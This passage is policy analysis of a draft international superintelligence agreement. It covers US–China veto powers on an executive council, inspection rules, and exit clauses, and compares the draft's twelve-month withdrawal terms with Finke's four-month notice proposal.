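Reserved seats take little to provide and give powerful states control over the body they are joining. The IAEA's Board, for example, reserves seats for states with advanced nuclear technology. In the draft superintelligence agreement, the United States and China are the only initial members of an executive council. Each has a veto, and together they can amend the agreement for all parties.

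This would suit Trump's preference for dealing directly with Xi, but the veto goes too far. A special inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of the whole council, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Routine monitoring and each country's own intelligence would continue, but the veto would weaken the assurance the agreement is meant to provide. A better rule would let the other council member order a limited number of inspections each year. Other states would also have little reason to accept amendments that two governments could impose on them. The agreement could give them a vote on new obligations but not on which American or Chinese sites to inspect.

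Exit clauses can make a government more willing to join, because it can leave if circumstances change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends limits for a fixed period. An organisation created at the start would then set the conditions for relaxing them. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave after four months' notice. He chose four months because that was the fastest anyone had built a large frontier data centre, and he wanted members to have time to respond if an outsider started building one.

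The superintelligence draft makes leaving much harder. A state must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, remove or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it later tried to build superintelligence, other members could respond with sabotage or military strikes. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept these terms, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be dangerous.

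Finke's terms are more likely to attract both countries, but they would provide less protection. Companies could spend the fixed period preparing to race as soon as it ended, and a government could give notice once its preparations were complete. One compromise would be to keep the four months' notice but leave inspectors in place until the last day, so the other side could see what the departing state was doing and prepare as well.
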